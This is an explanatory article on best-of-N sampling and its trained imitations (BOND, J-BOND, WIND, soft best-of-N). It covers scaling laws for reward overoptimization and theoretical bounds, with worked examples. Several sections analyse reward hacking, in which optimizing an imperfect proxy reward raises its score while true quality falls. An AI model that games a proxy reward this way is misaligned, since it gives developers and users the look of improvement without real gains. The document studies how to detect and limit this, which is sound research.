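*BOND*, which Google DeepMind released in July 2024, starts from the same mathematics as variational best-of-N but minimizes a weighted average of the forward and reverse KL, called the Jeffreys divergence. Minimizing the forward KL amounts to fine-tuning on winners, and minimizing the reverse KL amounts to reinforcement learning on log quantiles. In tests on XSum, a collection of news articles with one-sentence summaries, with N = 4, 8 and 16, equal weights brought the model close to best-of-N on both divergences, while training on one alone left the other higher.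 The mixture also raised reward quantiles about as much as the reverse KL alone. The forward KL alone raised them less, which is further evidence that fine-tuning on winners is not enough.

A large N makes this approach difficult because the forward part needs N draws for each training example and the power N − 1 magnifies any error in the estimated quantiles. BOND avoids both problems by using a small N repeatedly, with each round imitating best-of-N sampling from the model trained in the previous round. Taking the best of N draws from a best-of-N policy is the same as taking the best of N² draws from the reference model, because raising t^N to the power N gives t^(N²). Ten rounds of best-of-2 would amount to best-of-1,024 if each round of imitation were perfect. On XSum, models trained with a fixed N stopped improving, while the iterative versions kept improving with essentially the same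 tradeoff between reward quantile and KL.

The practical version, J-BOND, uses three responses per prompt, two from the moving reference model and one from the model in training. The better of the reference model's two responses becomes a fine-tuning example. The trained model's response receives a reward of −log 16 if it scores below both of the others, and 0 otherwise. This is a crude substitute for log u, but it is correct on average for a median response, which scores below both with probability 1/4, since a quarter of −log 16 is −log 2, the logarithm of one half. The moving reference model is a running average of the trained model's weights, and in the main experiments it shifted 2% of the way towards the current weights at each step. This produced the same rise in reward as replacing the reference model outright every 50 steps, with less drift.

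On Gemma 7B, J-BOND achieved a better trade-off between reward and KL than REINFORCE did at any of four penalty strengths from 0.001 to 1. REINFORCE is a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm than PPO. The 2025 conference version of *BOND* adds that J-BOND's advantage also held in side-by-side comparisons and on standard benchmarks. Google used J-BOND to train released models, including Gemma 1.1, RecurrentGemma and CodeGemma 1.1.

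J-BOND has no final N, so it lacks the limit on KL divergence that comes with choosing one. In the Gemma experiments, its KL divergence rose steadily for as long as training continued, so the developer has to decide when to stop.

*Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) shows that iterative best-of-N, repeated without any pull back towards the original reference model, converges on a policy that no other policy can beat more than half the time under the reward being optimized. Its algorithm, WIND, approaches such a policy with less computation by sampling two responses per prompt and training on which one wins. After three rounds on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, WIND's clearest advantages over a variant of J-BOND were in conversation, where it scored 8.20 against 7.78 on MT-Bench (graded out of 10 by GPT-4), and in running time. It scored 77.2% against 76.1% on GSM8K, a test of grade-school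 mathematics, and 65.9% against 65.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

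## What do these results change about reward overoptimization?

Overoptimization begins when increasing the proxy reward lowers the gold reward. Measuring it requires gold scores at many levels of optimization, and human judgements are too expensive for that, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring one as preferred, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the labels. A language model with 1.2 billion parameters generated the responses, and the gold model scored the ones the proxies selected.

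### The 2022 laws

As N grew, gold reward first rose and later fell. Writing d for √KL, Gao and colleagues found that a two-parameter curve described best-of-N well:

R = d(α − βd).

R is the gain in gold reward over the reference model, in standard deviations of the gold score. The researchers chose this form after seeing data up to N = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and then tested it up to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The curve still fit, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to the data used to choose it. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold reward peaked later and higher.

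For reinforcement learning with PPO, the best fit was

R = d(α − β log d).

This curve is infinitely steep at d = 0, so it cannot be right for very small amounts of training. Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy reward but not the gold reward at a given KL, and had much the same effect as stopping early, although the authors suspect this result depends on their training settings.

In "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization," reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N to reach the same gold reward, and more KL before the gold reward fell. The paper therefore warns against using KL to compare how hard different methods have optimized. The two methods looked much more alike in plots of gold reward against proxy reward.

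With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, gold reward under the best-of-N law peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2.5, where the gain is α²/(4β) = 1.25. This peak corresponds to a KL divergence of d² = 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 draws.

| N | KL by the standard formula (nats) | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 1.16 |

The curve is very flat near its peak. Ten draws give 72% of the maximum gain, and going from 100 to 1,400 draws adds only 0.07. The gain would not fall back to zero until 25 nats, or about 200 billion draws. With the same α and β, the reinforcement-learning law would peak at almost 3,000 nats, so the coefficients of the two laws are not comparable either.

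These smooth curves are averages over many prompts. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the response the proxy scored highest among 10 was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 responses, it was a sentence about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34, and among 30,000, it was a sentence about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55.

### What the corrected KL changes

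Beirami and colleagues showed that the standard KL formula for best-of-N is only an upper bound, so correcting the 2022 curves can only move best-of-N points to the left, toward lower KL. Their gold scores stay the same because the gold model scored the responses themselves. The advantage of best-of-N over reinforcement learning at equal KL can therefore only grow.

Suppose the true KL were 20% below the formula at every N. In the example above, α would rise from 1 to about 1.12 and β from 0.2 to 0.25. The peak would move from 6.25 nats to 5, but it would still occur at about 1,400 draws, with a gold reward of 1.25. A developer deciding when to stop drawing needs only N and the gold reward, which the correction doesn't change.

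In practice, the gap would grow with N instead of staying at 20%, so the curve could also change shape. On a prompt with a few probable responses, the true KL and the gold reward both level off at very large N, so the 2022 law, under which the gold reward keeps falling, cannot hold there.

The correction is probably small for most of the 2022 data, because the prompts covered a broad range of written instructions and the formula is nearly exact for most answers of a sentence or more. In the riddle, only the two-word answer that won at N = 10 looks probable enough for the correction to matter.

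### Efficient on the proxy, wrong on the gold

The near-optimal win rate of best-of-N is measured under the proxy, so it offers no protection when the proxy is wrong. Suppose a proxy ranks responses exactly as the gold reward does, except that the 0.1% it scores highest are the worst under the gold reward. The two rewards disagree on only about 0.2% of random pairs, so the proxy would look very accurate on an ordinary accuracy test.

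| N | Win rate under the proxy | Win rate under the gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.9% | 90.0% |
| 30 | 96.8% | 93.9% |
| 100 | 99.0% | 89.6% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 36.8% |

The gold win rate peaks at around 30 draws and then falls sharply, because best-of-1,000 has a 63% chance of drawing at least one of the flawed responses and always returns one if it does.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to responses unlike those on which the proxy was trained. A reward model might learn that longer answers are better, for instance, and keep scoring them higher after the extra length has stopped helping. Random noise alone would not cause the fall. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, the gold reward keeps rising with the proxy reward, but more slowly. It rises half as fast if the variances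 are equal.

Gui and colleagues' BoNBoN experiments could not have detected overoptimization, because the same reward model ranked the training responses and scored the finished models. Amini and colleagues used a separate reward model for scoring, which is a better test, but two reward models can share the same mistakes.

### How fast the gain can grow

The square root of KL in these laws has a theoretical basis. In *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, Mroueh (2024) proves that a policy's gain in average reward can grow no faster than √KL if the reward has sub-Gaussian tails under the reference model, meaning that extreme scores are about as rare as in a normal distribution, or rarer. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, give a short proof for normally distributed rewards. If σ is the standard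 deviation of the reward, a standard inequality gives, for every positive t,

gain ≤ KL/t + tσ²/2.

Minimizing the right-hand side over t gives gain ≤ σ√(2·KL). With KL = 6.25 nats and σ = 1, the limit is 3.54, well above the 1.25 in the worked example.

This limit is looser but still valid when the standard formula replaces the true KL, so the 2024 correction does not invalidate it. However, the limit does not predict overoptimization, because it rises indefinitely. Mroueh also extends the result from proxy to gold reward, where the proxy's errors reduce the guaranteed improvement.

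Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts with DPO, IPO and SLiC, a related method that also learns directly from preference pairs. Their gold standard was how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset. This win rate rose and then fell as KL increased, and models with a loose KL constraint often did best after only a quarter of the training data. IPO was the least prone to this, and the largest model trained with it showed little or no decline. That is mildly encouraging for BoNBoN, which uses IPO's loss but was not tested in the study.

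The 2022 reinforcement-learning law fitted these results well. A quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-N law, fitted about equally well, so the data do not show which curve is right.

### Is best-of-N optimal when the reward model is wrong?

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how much true reward a method can obtain from an imperfect proxy. They measure the proxy's error by ε, the root-mean-square difference between proxy and true reward on the reference model's responses. They then compare best-of-N with a better policy and bound its shortfall in average true reward. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is

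shortfall ≤ C/N + ε√N.

C is the coverage coefficient, which is large when the reference model rarely generates the responses that the better policy makes likely. With more draws, the candidates are more likely to include a good response, so C/N falls. The other term rises because best-of-N can make a response up to N times as likely as it is under the reference model, including responses that the proxy badly overrates.

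Balancing the two terms gives a shortfall of order ε^(2/3), and provably no choice of N does better in the worst case. The best any method can achieve is of order ε. For ε = 0.001, again ignoring constants, the shortfall is 0.01 for Best-of-N and 0.001 for the best possible method. Best-of-N also achieves order ε if the improved policy never makes any response much more likely than the reference model does.

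Their algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, reaches the better rate in general. It weights each response by how far its proxy reward exceeds a threshold, divided by a constant β, and gives no weight to responses below the threshold. Because β limits how far the policy can drift, N can grow without causing overoptimization.

The experiments support the warning about large N more clearly than the case for the new algorithm. With the small model Phi-3-Mini and the weakest of four reward models, taking the best of 8,192 responses lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 5.6%, while the new algorithm raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and the new algorithm raised it by 12.4%. Many of the differences across tasks were not statistically significant, even though the comparison favored the new algorithm by using its best β but a fixed N for best-of-N.

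Adam Block, who co-wrote that paper, returned to the question in March 2026 with *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026). Sriraman and Block argue that average reward is the wrong measure of success when the only evidence is people's choices between pairs of responses. Multiplying all of a proxy's scores by ten changes its squared error but not the response that best-of-N returns. Sriraman and Block instead measure success by win rate under the true reward, and the proxy's error by the share of random pairs on which it disagrees with the true reward. By these measures, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

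The two results are compatible. The examples that make best-of-N look bad in the 2025 paper involve rare responses with extreme rewards, which can change an average a lot but barely affect a win rate. Win rate seems the more natural measure when a bad answer is merely less helpful, but it counts every loss equally, so it leaves out the severity of a loss, which matters most when an answer could be dangerous.

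On either measure, setting N too high still leads to reward hacking, in which the proxy reward rises without a real improvement. In the 2026 bound, the loss grows roughly as N times the share of misjudged pairs. For the flawed proxy above, that product is 0.2 at N = 100 and 2 at N = 1,000, where the bound no longer guarantees anything.

Sriraman and Block's remedy is to draw N responses and return one at random from the top N/M, where the developer fixes M in advance. However large N is, no response becomes much more than M times as likely as in a single draw. With the flawed proxy and M = 30, the gold win rate stays at about 95% with 1,000 draws, compared with 37% for best-of-N. The method prevents the decline that comes from extra draws, but it can still fail if M is badly chosen. With M = 1,000 and very many draws, nearly every response it returned would be flawed.

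### Softening the selection

Soft best-of-N, which Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) analyse in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, also chooses at random but favours higher scores. The probability that it returns a response with score r is proportional to exp(r/λ). For the four explanations of the blue sky, with scores of 1.7, −0.4, 2.3 and 0.3, it returns the best one 57% of the time and the runner-up 31% when λ = 1. At λ = 0.1 it returns the best one more than 99% of the time, and as λ approaches zero the method becomes ordinary best-of-N.

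With λ fixed, soft best-of-N's output distribution approaches the optimal policy of KL-regularized reinforcement learning as N grows, and the KL divergence between the two shrinks in proportion to 1/N. In an example with three possible responses, ordinary best-of-N falls well short of the best possible tradeoff between average reward and KL divergence until N is about 50. Soft best-of-N can stay close to that tradeoff throughout if λ is not too small.

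In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) study the same method with an imperfect proxy. They replace raw scores with reward quantiles and show that the KL divergence then stays below 1/λ for every N. In their experiment, a 1-billion-parameter model answered prompts designed to elicit harmful responses, and another language model judged how harmless the answers were. With a weak reward model, ordinary best-of-N got worse at large N, and softening reduced the damage. The effect was small, since all scores with that reward model were between about 0.48 and 0.52 on a normalized scale.

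### How much preference data the gain requires

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons gave better gold scores, but they found no simple law for the relationship. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, their proxies were barely better than chance. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed that the highest achievable gold reward grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

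The argument treats alignment as picking the best of many independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of m draws lies about σ√(2 log m) above the mean. A dataset of M comparisons covers at most 2M responses and provides no information about the rest, so it can support a gain of only about σ√(2 log M). The KL divergence also limits the gain to σ√(2·KL), and the lower of the two limits applies.

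To test this, they used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward at any N up to 8,192. They still use the standard formula to place best-of-N on the KL axis, but their main result doesn't depend on it because they find the peak by searching over N.

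For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward (R²) and log M explained 99.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The two curves are hard to tell apart because √log M only rises from 2.5 to 3.6 over the whole range. When the researchers added realistic noise to the labels, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better. The evidence for √log M comes mainly from the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, where it fitted significantly better. Growth proportional to M or √M fitted much worse throughout.

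The experiment always used 300 comparisons per prompt, so larger datasets also had more prompts, and the results don't separate the two effects. The theory explains why the gain stops growing, but not why it reverses. Its ideal proxy scores each response by its expected gold reward given the data, so optimizing the proxy harder never lowers the expected gold reward. The reward models that developers train don't have this guarantee.
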